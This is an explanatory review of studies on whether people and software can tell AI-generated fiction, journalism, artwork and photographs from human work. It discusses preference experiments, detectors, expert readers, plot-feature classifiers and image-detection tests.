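An odds ratio of 1 means that readers had no preference, a higher one means that they favoured the AI excerpts, and a lower one means that they favoured the human ones. Readers had to choose one excerpt or the other, so each choice for the AI was also a choice against the human writer. The ratio counts both, which is why its formula includes a square and why the preference looks stronger than it was. An odds ratio of 5.42 means that readers chose the AI excerpt 70% of the time, which is a little over twice as often as the human one, not five times as often.

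The table gives the odds ratios and, in brackets, the approximate share of choices that went to the AI excerpt.

| Type of AI text and question | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, closer to the author's style | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Prompted, better written | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Fine-tuned, closer to the author's style | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| Fine-tuned, better written | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |

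Trained readers chose the human writing over text from prompted chatbots nearly three times out of four. Chakrabarty and colleagues call this a six- to eight-fold preference, but that figure is an odds ratio, and readers chose the human writing less than three times as often as the AI's. General readers had no preference on style and modestly preferred the AI's writing quality.

When the models were fine-tuned, both groups of readers preferred the AI text on both quality and style. The trained readers preferred it only slightly on quality, choosing it between 52% and 63% of the time, given the uncertainty in the odds ratio. Their preference on style was much stronger, as one might expect, since each model had trained on an author's complete works while the human writers had 20 samples to study, plus whatever they had read before. Fine-tuning taught the models to imitate particular authors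 very well, but it's less clear that trained readers thought the models wrote better than the MFA writers.

The change between the two conditions isn't entirely due to fine-tuning, because the prompted excerpts came from three models and covered 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came from GPT-4o alone and covered 30. Comparing the results author by author removes part of this problem. For 24 of the 30 authors, readers chose the AI more often on quality after fine-tuning than before, and the typical gain was 13 percentage points. On style, the AI gained for 29 authors, typically by 34 points. But these figures mainly describe general readers' taste, because they pool the two groups of readers and each fine-tuned excerpt had seven times as many judgments from general readers as from trained ones.

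General readers also disagreed widely with one another. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. On the quality of prompted text, kappa was 0.41 among trained readers and only 0.08 among general readers. The 57% preference among general readers was therefore a small overall tilt towards the AI, in a group whose members agreed on which excerpts were better little more often than chance would produce.

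A New York Times quiz, which Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, found a similarly small preference for AI writing. More than 86,000 readers compared passages by people and by AI without knowing which was which, and 54% preferred the AI's. But the readers chose to take part, and their large number can't make up for the narrow choice of passages.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon wanted these results to bear on copyright. When American courts decide whether copying a book was fair use, they consider whether the copy harms the market for the original. The researchers argue that an imitation readers prefer can take sales from the author without copying any sentences. They put the median cost of fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words at $81 per author, compared with $25,000 for a manuscript of that length by one of the MFA writers. The $81 doesn't cover the work of steering the model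 and editing the raw text into a readable novel.

### Clichés and the detector Pangram

The researchers ran the excerpts through Pangram, a commercial detector. It flagged 97% of the excerpts from prompted chatbots as machine-made, but only 3% of those from models of the same generation fine-tuned on one author's books. It flagged none of the human excerpts. Another detector, GPTZero, flagged 91% of the prompted excerpts and none of the fine-tuned ones.

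These percentages are imprecise because they come from small samples. There were 30 excerpts from fine-tuned models, one for each author, so 3% is a single excerpt, and the true hit rate for such text could plausibly be as high as 17%. There were no false alarms among the 150 human excerpts, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 2%.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then asked whether trained readers dislike the features that Pangram detects. When trained readers compared prompted excerpts with human ones, they were much less likely to choose excerpts with higher Pangram scores. For style, the odds of being chosen were about one-sixth as high at the top of Pangram's scale as at the bottom. But Pangram classified nearly all of these excerpts correctly, so its score was almost equivalent to a label of human or machine. The correlation therefore adds little to the finding that trained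 readers preferred the human excerpts.

A mediation analysis estimated how much weaker the connection between a high Pangram score and rejection by a trained reader would be if high- and low-scoring excerpts contained equally many clichés. By this estimate, the density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of the connection for prompted text. For fine-tuned text it accounted for 1.3%, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Clichés and two other features of style together accounted for 25.4% of the connection for prompted text and none of it for fine-tuned text.

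Fine-tuning evidently removed something that both Pangram and the trained readers responded to, but clichés were a small part of it. Chakrabarty and colleagues go further and conclude that readers' preferences reversed because fine-tuning removed the stylistic quirks of AI text, such as clichés. But clichés explain about a sixth of the trained readers' dislike of detectable text, and about three quarters of it is unrelated to any of the features the researchers measured. They also didn't add or remove clichés to see how readers would react, so readers may have disliked other faults in the excerpts that contained clichés. And after fine-tuning, Pangram flagged so few of the AI excerpts that there was little detectable text left to dislike. The analysis applies only to the trained readers, because general readers had not disliked detectable text to begin with.

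### Preferring a text and identifying it

None of these readers had to say which excerpt a machine had generated, so we can't calculate their hit rate or false-alarm rate. But we can estimate how often they would have been right if they had assumed that the better text was the human one, as readers of poems and stories often seem to. Trained readers who followed this rule would have been right about 73% of the time with prompted text (a d′ of about 0.9) and 42% of the time with fine-tuned text. General readers would have been right 43% of the time with prompted text and 30% of the time with fine-tuned text. Their 43% is not far from the scores that such readers actually got with ChatGPT's poems and in one of Sears and Weisberg's experiments.

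Trained readers may know better than to rely on taste alone. They could recognise a machine's habits in writing they admire, or notice that a human excerpt is clumsy in a way that machines are not. But judging only by taste would have helped them identify a prompted chatbot's writing and misled them about a fine-tuned model's, and they could not have told from the excerpt which kind of machine they were dealing with.

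Chakrabarty and colleagues cite reporting in The New Yorker in which even accomplished novelists struggled to tell fine-tuned models' imitations from human writing. That reporting bears more directly on whether people can identify machine writing than the researchers' own experiment does.

Imitation is also an unusual task for a writer. An MFA graduate's own fiction might have beaten the fine-tuned models even where the same graduate's imitation of Atwood didn't, and readers can't compare a new author's voice with a famous original. The models are from 2024, and newer models may write quite differently when prompted. Trained readers may still be able to notice prompted text, since the five Korean literature students in Park and colleagues' study all ranked GPT-5.2's poems last when the model had ordinary instructions.

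A 450-word excerpt tests sentences and voice, but hardly tests plot. Chakrabarty and colleagues chose this length partly because the models of the time couldn't keep a plot and its themes consistent over thousands of words, though they expected that models eventually would. In August 2025, Lawrence was sure that human authors would win every contest if he could get people to read eight novellas of 20,000 words each, but he couldn't find enough readers or persuade busy novelists to write them.

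## Readers who write with chatbots, and the signs they rely on

People who say they can feel a machine behind a text are usually inferring that a machine wrote it because the writing feels wrong. That feeling is evidence only if machine-made writing causes it more often than human writing does. It misled most readers of ChatGPT's poems, who took easy verse for human and difficult verse for machine-made. But a few readers in the experiments on fiction seemed to know what to look for, and they shared experience with chatbots rather than with literature.

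In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) looked among people who write with chatbots for those best at recognizing machine-written text. Their main test used journalism, not creative work, but it shows how accurate a single reader can be and what such a reader notices.

### Nine readers and 300 articles

Russell and colleagues collected 150 articles from eight American publications, including The New York Times and National Geographic. They had chatbots write a counterpart to each article from its title, subtitle, approximate length and where it was published. The 300 texts made up five batches of 60, with equal numbers of human and machine-made articles in each. Readers saw one article at a time without its title, so they couldn't match the pairs. They labelled it as human or machine-made, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted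 the passages that had swayed them and explained their decision in a paragraph.

Five freelancers read the first batch of articles, half written by people and half by GPT-4o. Four of them didn't use chatbots, or didn't use them for writing. These four labelled 56.7% of the machine-made articles "machine", but also 52.5% of the human ones, and still rated their confidence at 4.03 on average. One of them used chatbots every day at a job in finance, so exposure alone wasn't enough. The fifth freelancer, who edited chatbot text daily, got nearly everything right. The researchers then recruited four more people with backgrounds similar to the fifth freelancer's. On average, these five "experts" labelled 92.7% of the machine-made articles in the same batch "machine", and only 3.3% of the human ones.

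Sensitivity (d′) was therefore about 0.11 for the non-experts and 3.3 for the experts. Both figures use the false-alarm rates in the article's text, because the 3.3% rate given there for experts matches the average of their individual results. The article's summary table has slightly different rates, 51.7% for non-experts and 4.0% for experts, which would make d′ 0.13 and 3.2.

The non-experts' result is common. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people judged news texts by six models and did no better than chance with any model. Experience reading students' work helps a little. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such experiments, includes a test by Fiedler and Döpke in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of machine-made academic texts and 64% of human ones (d′ of about 0.5).

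The experts' result needs more careful interpretation, because the researchers picked them for their accuracy. Russell and colleagues tried out ten new freelancers who wrote or edited for a living and often used chatbots, giving each of them five articles that had fooled most of the first readers. Five of the ten got at least four right, and four of those went on to score 90% or more on the batch. So six of the ten fell short despite having the right background, though the standard was demanding. The four later batches give a fairer estimate, since they played no part in the selection. On those, the experts' average hit rate was 85.5% and their false-alarm rate 6.2%, which makes d′ about 2.6. That is still far above anything readers achieved with ChatGPT's poems or stories.

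### One expert and a panel of five

Russell and colleagues made the later batches harder to judge. The second used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the third used GPT-4o again but had it paraphrase its articles sentence by sentence. The fourth used o1-pro, a model from late 2024 that reasons at length before it answers. For the fifth, they paid the experts to list the signs they looked for, compiled the lists into a guide, and prompted o1-pro to write articles that a reader with the guide would not recognize as machine-written.

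| Expert | Hit rate, all batches | False-alarm rate, all batches | Hit rate, o1-pro | Hit rate, disguised o1-pro | Errors in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 7% | 97% | 90% | 15 |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 90% | 87% | 36 |
| 3 | 59% | 2% | 17% | 0% | 64 |
| 4 | 97% | 6% | 100% | 100% | 13 |
| 5 | 93% | 1% | 93% | 93% | 12 |
| Majority vote | 99% | 0% | 97% | 100% | 1 |

Before o1-pro appeared, Expert 3 caught every article by Claude with no false alarms. This reader took contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually" as signs of a person. o1-pro used them freely, so Expert 3 caught only 5 of its 30 articles and then none of the 30 disguised ones. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* reports a Japanese experiment in which participants tended to think that a person had written the public comments generated by o1, a related model.

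Other experts made smaller mistakes. Expert 2, who relied heavily on a mental list of ChatGPT's favourite words and had never used Claude, mistook 9 of the 30 human-written articles in the Claude batch for AI writing. Expert 1 caught 27 of the 30 disguised AI articles but also misjudged 7 of the 30 articles by journalists in that batch.

The best-known figure from the study, one error in 300 articles, comes from a majority vote of five expert readers. The average expert made 28 errors, so an accusation from one reader is less reliable than the group's verdict. Voting removed nearly all of these errors because the readers looked for different signs and seldom misjudged the same article. One noticed invented names, another the flow of the argument, and another whether quotations sounded like speech.

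Only one of the detectors that Russell and colleagues tried performed about as well as the panel. A version of Pangram trained on disguised text caught 99.3% of the machine-made articles, as the panel did, but wrongly flagged 4 of the 150 human ones. GPTZero caught 85.3% overall but fewer than half of the 30 disguised articles. Binoculars, a free program, caught 2 of those 30. The researchers also had GPT-4o judge the articles using the experts' guide. In its best result, it caught 78% of the machine-made articles and wrongly flagged 10.7% of the human ones.

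General chatbots have since become much better at detecting machine-made text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave 2026 models a plain instruction and no guide. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully machine-made texts, the same share as the current version of Pangram, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents. The human experts were never tested on text from a model newer than o1-pro, so we can't tell from their results how well such readers do with text from 2026 chatbots.

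### What the experience consists of

*Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) reports a Czech experiment in which 254 people read pairs of passages, each about 100 words long, and picked the one a person had written. GPT-4o had written the other as a continuation of the same text. Frequent users of AI were right no more often than others. Half the participants were told after each pair whether they had been right, and they averaged 65.1% correct, against 55.4% for the rest. For a two-choice task, these scores correspond to a d′ of about 0.55 and 0.19.

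The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the experiments differed in many ways. Russell and colleagues' articles were about seven times as long as the Czech texts, and their experts were professionals who had passed a test. The Czech result suggests why editing chatbot text might teach people to recognize it better than asking a chatbot for recipes does. An editor knows where each draft came from and has to pay attention to its wording, which resembles the feedback that helped the Czech readers. Neither study tested that explanation directly.

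### A small test with stories

Russell and colleagues used fiction only in a pilot study, which they report in an appendix. They took 30 stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories from suggested ideas, and generated 30 more from the same ideas. Of the five original freelancers who judged them, the one expert caught 96.7% of the machine-made stories, and the four non-experts caught 62.5% on average.

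The appendix lists false-alarm rates from 77% to 93%, with the expert's the highest. These can't be right, because they would mean that the expert labelled nearly every story "machine", and they contradict the researchers' remark that non-experts did better on stories than on articles. The column probably gives the share of human stories that each reader labelled correctly. If so, the false-alarm rate was about 7% for the expert and 22% for the non-experts, and d′ was about 3.3 for the expert and 1.1 for the non-experts.

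Even on this reading, the evidence about fiction comes from one expert and 60 stories. The clues were also unusually easy to spot, because people on the forum wrote "u" for "you", typed in capitals and could be crude, and nobody had told the chatbot to do the same. An edited magazine story would offer few such clues, so the pilot doesn't show that experts can reliably identify machine-made fiction of the kind that publishers print or juries judge.

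### The signs each group trusted

Non-experts were suspicious of any fancy or uncommon word, while experts knew which words chatbots overused, such as "testament", "crucial" and "delve". Non-experts also expected people to write more correctly than machines, but experts knew that people make more mistakes. Non-experts treated a neutral tone as a sign of machine writing, which led them to judge many journalists' articles to be machine-written, since a neutral tone is normal in news writing.

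Vocabulary came up in 53% of the experts' explanations and sentence structure in 36%. The typical sentence patterns were "not only ... but also", "it's not this, it's that", and lists of exactly three things. Experts distrusted quotations in which every speaker sounded like the article, and vague, hopeful endings that summed up what came before. One expert noticed that chatbots kept using the same names for the people they made up. Someone named Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's.

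The experts could still recognize machine-written articles without their word list. They mentioned vocabulary in 57% of their correct explanations for plain o1-pro articles, but in only 42% of those for the disguised articles, which avoided the listed words. Humans also use those words, and when the experts mistook human writing for a machine's, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because a journalist had written "delve" or "crucial".

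Such signs also go out of date, and a reader who relies on an old one can wrongly accuse human writers of using AI. Russell and colleagues, summarizing the experts' explanations, listed dashes as a sign of a human writer, because chatbots in 2024 seemed to avoid them. A year later, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) listed overuse of the long dash among the best-known signs of AI text in *StoryScope*, and noted that GPT-5.4 had already cut back on it.

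### Mistakes that readers share

Readers' explanations don't establish what swayed them, so *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) compared thousands of judgments with the features of the texts. In six experiments, 4,600 people judged short profiles of Airbnb hosts, freelancers and people looking for a date. The machine-made profiles came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, which the researchers had fine-tuned on real profiles of the same type.

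In the three main experiments, participants were right between 50% and 52% of the time. Neither a cash bonus nor immediate feedback improved their accuracy. Yet they agreed with one another slightly more often than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.07). Since they agreed without being right, they must have shared some mistaken ideas, and Jakesch and colleagues identified several.

The researchers asked a separate group of 1,300 people to mark profiles that were nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, and used software to measure other features. Participants rightly associated nonsense and repetition with machines. They also became more suspicious when a profile had grammatical errors, long words or unusual word pairs, although all three were more common in profiles written by people. Mentions of family and the use of "I" made them more inclined to think a person had written the profile,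 but neither was a reliable sign. In the German experiment with GPT-3.5's stories, by contrast, "I" and "my" were strong signs of a human author, so whether a sign is valid depends on the model and the task.

A simple rule that flagged a profile as machine-made if at least a third of its raters had found it nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for the participants. People could therefore see some real differences in the text, but they made little use of them when judging who had written it. Jakesch and colleagues then used a program trained on the participants' judgments to select machine-made profiles that people would probably think were human. Participants judged 65.7% of these to be human work, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written.

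Fine-tuning may explain why feedback helped the Czech readers but not these readers. A model trained on Airbnb profiles writes more like Airbnb hosts, much as the models trained on one novelist's books produced prose without the usual signs of machine writing. Readers then have fewer consistent patterns to learn.

### Differences in how stories are built

A chatbot's maker can change which words it overuses, and a user can edit them out. *StoryScope* tested whether machine-made fiction would still differ from human fiction in plot, characters and handling of time. The researchers took 10,272 published short stories from Books3, a large collection of digitised books, and had an AI model write a prompt describing each one. Five models then wrote a story from every prompt: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Together with the originals, this made 61,608 stories,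 averaging nearly 5,000 words.

GPT-5.1 reduced a sample of 600 stories to outlines, compared the outlines and proposed questions whose answers seemed to differ between human and machine-made stories. After removing duplicates, the team had 304 questions with fixed answers, such as how often a story jumps in time. Gemini 3 Flash answered them for every story, and its answers agreed well with those of two human readers on a small sample. The team then set aside 47 questions about style and trained a program to classify stories using only the answers to the other 257, without the text of the stories.

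It scored 93.2% on a measure called macro-F1, which needs some explanation because machine-made stories outnumbered human ones five to one. A program that always answered "machine" would be 83% accurate. F1 is calculated separately for each kind of story as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For human stories, precision is the share of stories labelled human that people wrote, and recall is the share of human stories that the program labels correctly. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for human stories and the F1 for machine-made ones, so both groups count equally. The program that always answers "machine" identifies no human stories and has a macro-F1 of about 45%.

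The team's other published scores imply a hit rate of about 98% and a false-alarm rate of about 11%. By d′ that is as good as Russell and colleagues' experts on their first batch (about 3.2), but the program still mistook the plots of about one in nine published human stories for a machine's. Programs that read the actual words did better, with a macro-F1 above 99%, so for software, wording was a more reliable sign than plot in these unedited stories.

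The table shows some of the features that separated the two groups most consistently, with the five models averaged together.

| Feature of the story | Machine-made | Human |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator comments on the theme | 77% | 52% |
| There are no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The protagonist's own choice settles the ending | 69% | 46% |
| Emotion appears mainly as bodily sensation | 81% | 38% |
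| The text refers to other works by name | 24% | 47% |
| The protagonist's choices are morally ambiguous | 38% | 59% |
| Jumps in time, on a scale from 1 to 5 | 2.12 | 2.40 |

These differences between groups are real, but each is weak evidence of whether a particular story is machine-made. More than half of the human stories also had a narrator who commented on the theme. In an evenly mixed pile, a story with such a narrator would be machine-made about 60% of the time. For the most telling feature in the table, fear that appears as a tight chest and cold sweat, the figure is 68%. The program did well because it combined hundreds of answers, which no reader does. Nobody asked human readers to judge these stories, so whether people notice the differences is unknown.

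Some of the differences may also come from the experiment's design. The prompts had to convey the "essence / theme / style" of the original story. In one, an investigation forever changes the heroine's view of the living and the dead. A model given the moral in its instructions may well state it in the story, whereas the human author started without such a summary. Editors had also selected the human stories for publication, while the models' stories were single, unselected attempts.

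### Machine-made plots in rewritten prose

The team tested whether the plot signs would still work after the stories were edited. They had Gemini rewrite the passages in 278 of its own stories that contained clichés, overblown description and other common faults of AI prose. The plot-based program's macro-F1 fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%. This was a mild test, since it involved one model and didn't change the events of the stories.

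Desai and colleagues report a harder case, in which people wrote stories entirely in their own words from an AI model's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as a machine's in 98% of a small sample of these stories, and correctly judged that a person had written the prose in all of them. Gemini 4 Argon recognised only 30% of the ideas, so this ability varies greatly even among recent models. But the best result means that a machine's plot can be recognisable even when a person has written every sentence. Such a story is AI-assisted by the definition used here, and a reader who suspected from the plot that a machine wrote it would be right about the source of the ideas but wrong about the prose.

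An original plot doesn't prove that a person wrote the story. *StoryScope* measured how unusual each story was by its distance from the stories most similar to it. Human stories were more unusual on average, and about a quarter of the published human stories ranked among the rarest tenth of all stories, but so did 7% of the machine-made ones. Nor does a conventional, tidy story with a clear moral prove that a machine wrote it. People wrote such stories long before chatbots did, even though they resemble machine work on these measures.

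### When a sense of wrongness is evidence

A reader's hit rate divided by their false-alarm rate measures how informative their suspicion is. When the reader calls a text machine-made, the odds that it is change by this factor. The ratio was about 14 for Russell and colleagues' experts on the four later batches, and about 1.1 for the non-experts. If half the articles in a pile are machine-made, an expert's accusation is right about 93% of the time and a non-expert's about 52%. If one article in twenty is, the figures fall to 42% and 5%. In both cases, the non-expert's figure is close to the share of machine-made articles in the pile, so the accusation adds almost no information.

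So the argument from feeling has some force when the reader has worked closely with chatbot prose, the text is several hundred words long, and a prompted model whose habits the reader knows wrote it. The evidence for this is good for journalism but thin for fiction. The argument is weaker when the model is new to the reader, as Expert 3 discovered, and it may fail altogether when the model is fine-tuned. The taste of readers with literary training, such as the MFA writers, also helps only with prompted text.

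Most other readers who sense that a machine wrote a text are noticing something real in it but attributing it to the wrong cause. They may notice an awkward phrase in a profile, bland writing in a news report, or a poem that makes no sense on a first reading. People also produce all of these, in some cases more often than machines do. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) does not settle whether customers are right when they complain in online reviews that a book reads like AI.

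Readers who feel more confident aren't necessarily more accurate. Among the Czech readers who received no feedback, those who gave the highest confidence rating were right less than half the time. Like the readers of ChatGPT's poems, they wrongly assumed that the easier text was the human one, although they found GPT-4o's passage easier in about 70% of pairs. In the group that received feedback, the most confident answers were usually correct. Readers who have never checked their guesses against known answers can't tell which group they resemble.

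## Paintings, illustrations and photographs

Pictures, unlike text, can contain physical mistakes that suggest a machine made them, such as a hand with six fingers or a shadow that falls the wrong way. Image generators still often made such mistakes in 2024, but pictures with them were deliberately excluded from the best-known test of whether people can recognise machine-made art.

### Fifty pictures from 2024

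In autumn 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander posted 50 pictures and asked readers which ones a human had made. About 11,000 people took part, and he published the results on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*. The pictures covered Renaissance, nineteenth-century, modern and digital art. Humans had made 24 of them, including paintings by Gauguin, Klee and Basquiat, and the other 26 came from people who make pictures with AI.

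Alexander excluded machine-made pictures with garbled text or misshapen hands, and avoided most pictures in the familiar style of OpenAI's generator DALL-E. He also avoided human-made pictures with legible text, tangled bodies or a pop art style, all of which generators handled badly at the time. The test therefore measured whether people could tell the two groups apart by subtler differences in style and quality.

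The median score was 60%. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed all 542,208 judgments. Respondents labelled 58% of the machine-made pictures as machine-made, but also 37% of the human-made ones, giving a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.5.

Many respondents judged by style, although Alexander had warned them not to. If half the pictures in each style had been human-made, respondents would have called about 75% of the nineteenth-century pictures human, but only 31% of the digital ones. The worst errors fit this pattern. 84% of respondents thought *Paris Scene*, a machine-made Impressionist street view, was human-made, and 84% wrongly thought Mitchell Stuart's *Victorian Megaship* was machine-made. They were evenly split on the only human Impressionist painting, a village scene by Gauguin.

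Professional artists averaged 66%, people who hated AI art 64%, and those who were both 68%. Alexander especially liked *Ancient Gate*, a machine-made picture of a ruin. Ilzo, a digital artist, said she could tell a machine had made it because its ornaments had no logic, whereas human artists who don't know what a detail should be leave it vague. Her account is persuasive, but 91% of respondents also called the picture machine-made, so people didn't need to be artists to suspect it.

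Five people got 49 of the 50 right. Someone with average skill would do that less than once in a billion attempts, so luck can't explain it. They may be extraordinarily good at this, but they took the test online and unsupervised, and could have recognised some of the paintings or looked them up. Nobody has reported testing them again on new pictures.

Some of the evidence Alexander excluded has since lost its value. In 2024 legible text was a strong sign of a human artist. By October 2026 ChatGPT was putting real cartoonists' signatures on fake New Yorker cartoons, as May (2026) reported in *Now AI isn't just faking art, it's faking artists' signatures as well*. One cartoon carried a copy of Brendan Loper's signature, "BLOPER".

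### Favourite pictures

Alexander also asked people for their favourite picture. Machine-made works took the top two places and six of the top ten, but the overall preference for them was very small. They made up 55.6% of favourites, compared with 52.2% of the other pictures the same people judged.

In Chen and colleagues' figures, only 47% of the people with the lowest opinion of AI art chose a machine-made favourite, slightly less than the share of machine-made pictures in the test. This doesn't support Alexander's claim that even people who loathed AI art preferred it when they didn't know its origin. He based that claim on their two most popular favourites, which were also machine-made, as were half of their top ten. Of the people in Chen and colleagues' group who did choose a machine-made favourite, 80% believed that a person had made it.

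Respondents judged their favourite picture to be human-made 77% of the time, while others judged the same pictures to be human-made 55% of the time. The gap appeared for all fifty pictures and was about as large for machine-made favourites as for human-made ones. Respondents named their favourite after making all their guesses, so some may have chosen from the pictures they already thought were human-made.

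Chen and colleagues found the same link in Porter and Machery's second poetry experiment. The 230 readers who were told nothing about a poem's origin rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. They were 11.5 percentage points more likely to answer "human" for each extra point they gave a poem for quality, on a scale from 1 to 7. As with the Czech readers of GPT-4.5's stanzas, the same people gave both answers, and they could have formed either judgment first.

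### Artists, crowdworkers and software

Ha, Passananti and colleagues (2024), in *Organic or Diffused*, compared people with detectors on the same pictures. They gathered 280 works by 53 artists in seven styles, from anime to watercolour, and turned captions of some of these works into prompts for five generators, which produced 350 pictures. They cropped out the artists' signatures because many machine-made pictures had none.

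The judges were 177 paid online workers, 3,803 professional artists who volunteered through social media, and 13 prominent artists who the researchers knew had experience spotting AI pictures. Each person judged 20 pictures. The scores leave out "not sure" answers.

| Judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 59% | 41% | 0.5 |
| Professional artists | 75% | 24% | 1.4 |
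| Expert artists | 85% | 21% | 1.9 |
| Illuminarty (detector) | 95% | 67% | 1.2 |
| Optic (detector) | 99% | 24% | 3.0 |
| Hive (detector) | 97% | 0% | 4 or more |

The online workers did about as well as Alexander's readers, but the professional artists did better than those in Alexander's test (75% correct against 66%). The most likely reason is that Alexander had removed the faults that artists are good at finding. Ha and colleagues describe no such filtering, and their artists often mentioned hands, hair and lines that didn't fit together. The experts also knew what materials can do. In one supposed watercolour, they noticed white painted over dark, which transparent paint can't produce. Professionals were right about 82% of cartoons but only 66% of oil and acrylic paintings.

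Even the experts' accuracy depended on knowing the generator. They caught 96% of pictures by Stable Diffusion XL but only 65% of those by Adobe Firefly, the newest of the five, though each figure is based on few pictures. They also mistook human errors for a generator's. In a painting of a moonlit bedroom, the artist had carelessly put the shadow of a window latch slightly out of place, and the experts attributed the mistake to a generator.

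A 21% false-alarm rate would do a lot of harm in an art contest. If one in twenty entries were machine-made, only about 18% of such an expert's accusations would be right.

Ha and colleagues recommend combining people with software, but adding an expert to Hive helped only with pictures altered by Glaze, a program that artists use to stop AI models from copying their style. Hive missed about a fifth of the machine-made pictures altered by Glaze, while the experts missed 9%. On ordinary pictures, adding an expert lowered accuracy from 98% to 92%.

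### Is it a real photograph?

Whether a photograph is real is a different question from whether a person made a picture. A real photograph records light from a scene in front of a camera, so an impossible shadow is evidence that it is fake, and people can check whether the scene existed. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, someone posted a generated image of severe damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster. Kamali and colleagues recount that Network Rail stopped trains until it had inspected the bridge. The inspection settled whether the damage was real, so nobody had to analyse the image.

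A painter can invent a scene, and a wrong shadow may be deliberate or a mistake. Some of Alexander's readers insisted that the anatomy in Savoldo's *The Mourning of Christ* was too bad for a human to have painted, but Savoldo painted it in 1515. Sketches, unfinished versions or the order of the layers of paint would be better evidence of how a painting was made. For photographs, whether the image is faked and whether a machine made it are separate questions, since a person can fake a photograph by hand, and a generator can replace one object in a real one. Signed records from cameras and editing software can help answer both.

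Microsoft researchers tested photographs with an online game called "Real or Not". In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025) analysed about 287,000 judgments that 12,500 people made during one week of August 2024. Players were right 62% of the time, which Roca and colleagues call slightly better than flipping a coin. They did best with pictures of people and worst with landscapes. About two thirds of the pictures they saw were machine-made, so somebody who answered "AI" every time would have scored about 67%. Players still had some ability to tell real pictures from machine-made ones, with a d′ of about 0.6, where 0 means no ability to tell them apart.

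Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, used pictures of men and women made by Midjourney v7, a newer generator. Pavão used the captions of real photographs as prompts, ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results. In sessions of 20 pictures, 165 people were right 54% of the time on average. That is too far above 50% to be luck, so the title overstates the result, but such a small advantage is of little use for judging one picture. Slower answers were more often right, which may mean that looking longer helps or only that careful people take their time.

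People have done far better in other tests. *Characterizing Photorealism*, the project that supplied the pictures for the intelligence analysts' test, drew more than 50,000 participants, according to Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?*. They correctly identified 76% of the generated pictures and 74% of the real ones. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, found that 1,664 adults averaged 85% on portraits that ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 had generated in July 2025.

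| Test | Generators | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roca and colleagues | Several, up to 2024 | 63% | about 40% | 0.6 |
| *Characterizing Photorealism* | Several, up to 2024 | 76% | 26% | 1.3 |
| Pavão | Midjourney v7 (2025) | 52% | 44% | 0.2 |
| Kim and Kim | ChatGPT-4o, Imagen 3 (2025) | 85% | 14% | 2.1 |

The highest and lowest scores both come from 2025 generators, so the choice of pictures must matter at least as much as the year. Pavão kept only the most convincing pictures. Kim and Kim used two generators and one collection of real portraits, and showed people four practice pictures with the answers, so viewers may have learned to recognize the look of each source. Accuracy also fell with age, from about 88% among people in their twenties to 66% among those in their sixties.

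AI models have since overtaken people at telling which of those portraits are generated. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, tested 19 general AI models on them. The best June 2026 models only matched adults in their twenties and thirties, but in July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, about four points above people in their twenties. Claude Fable 5 identified every generated portrait but also labelled 23% of the real photographs as generated, whereas people didn't favour either answer.

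None of these tests used 2026 generators such as Nano Banana 2 and GPT Image 2, which *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) lists in its references. Pictures from these generators may be harder to recognise as machine-made, but the scores above can't show how much harder.

### A real photograph that most people rejected

The picture that players of "Real or Not" misjudged most often was a real photograph of American troops in Afghanistan, from the United States National Archives. Only 12.6% judged it to be real. Of the more than 1,000 pictures in the game, players had a success rate below 20% on just three, all real photographs from those archives.

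Roca and colleagues point to the photograph's unusual light and colours, and to a helicopter whose rotor blades seem frozen. A fast shutter makes real blades look this way, but someone who didn't know that could think an image generator had made a mistake. They also suggest that people associate AI with polished, studio-like pictures. If so, a skilled photographer is more likely to be falsely accused of using AI than someone with a cheap phone.

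The players' verdict had no consequences, unlike a verdict in a contest or a newsroom. If a contest jury had rejected the photograph by the same margin, looking at it again would have done little to correct the mistake. The photographer would have needed the original file, other shots from the same moment or the archive's record to show that it was real.

### Teaching people to find faults

The half-hour lesson for intelligence analysts followed a written guide, *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (2024). One example is a picture of Bill Gates sitting on the ground. The scene is unlikely but possible, and the visible hand looks normal. But the legs merge so that one foot is missing, the skin is too glossy for the gloomy setting, and the ear doesn't match a real photograph of Gates.

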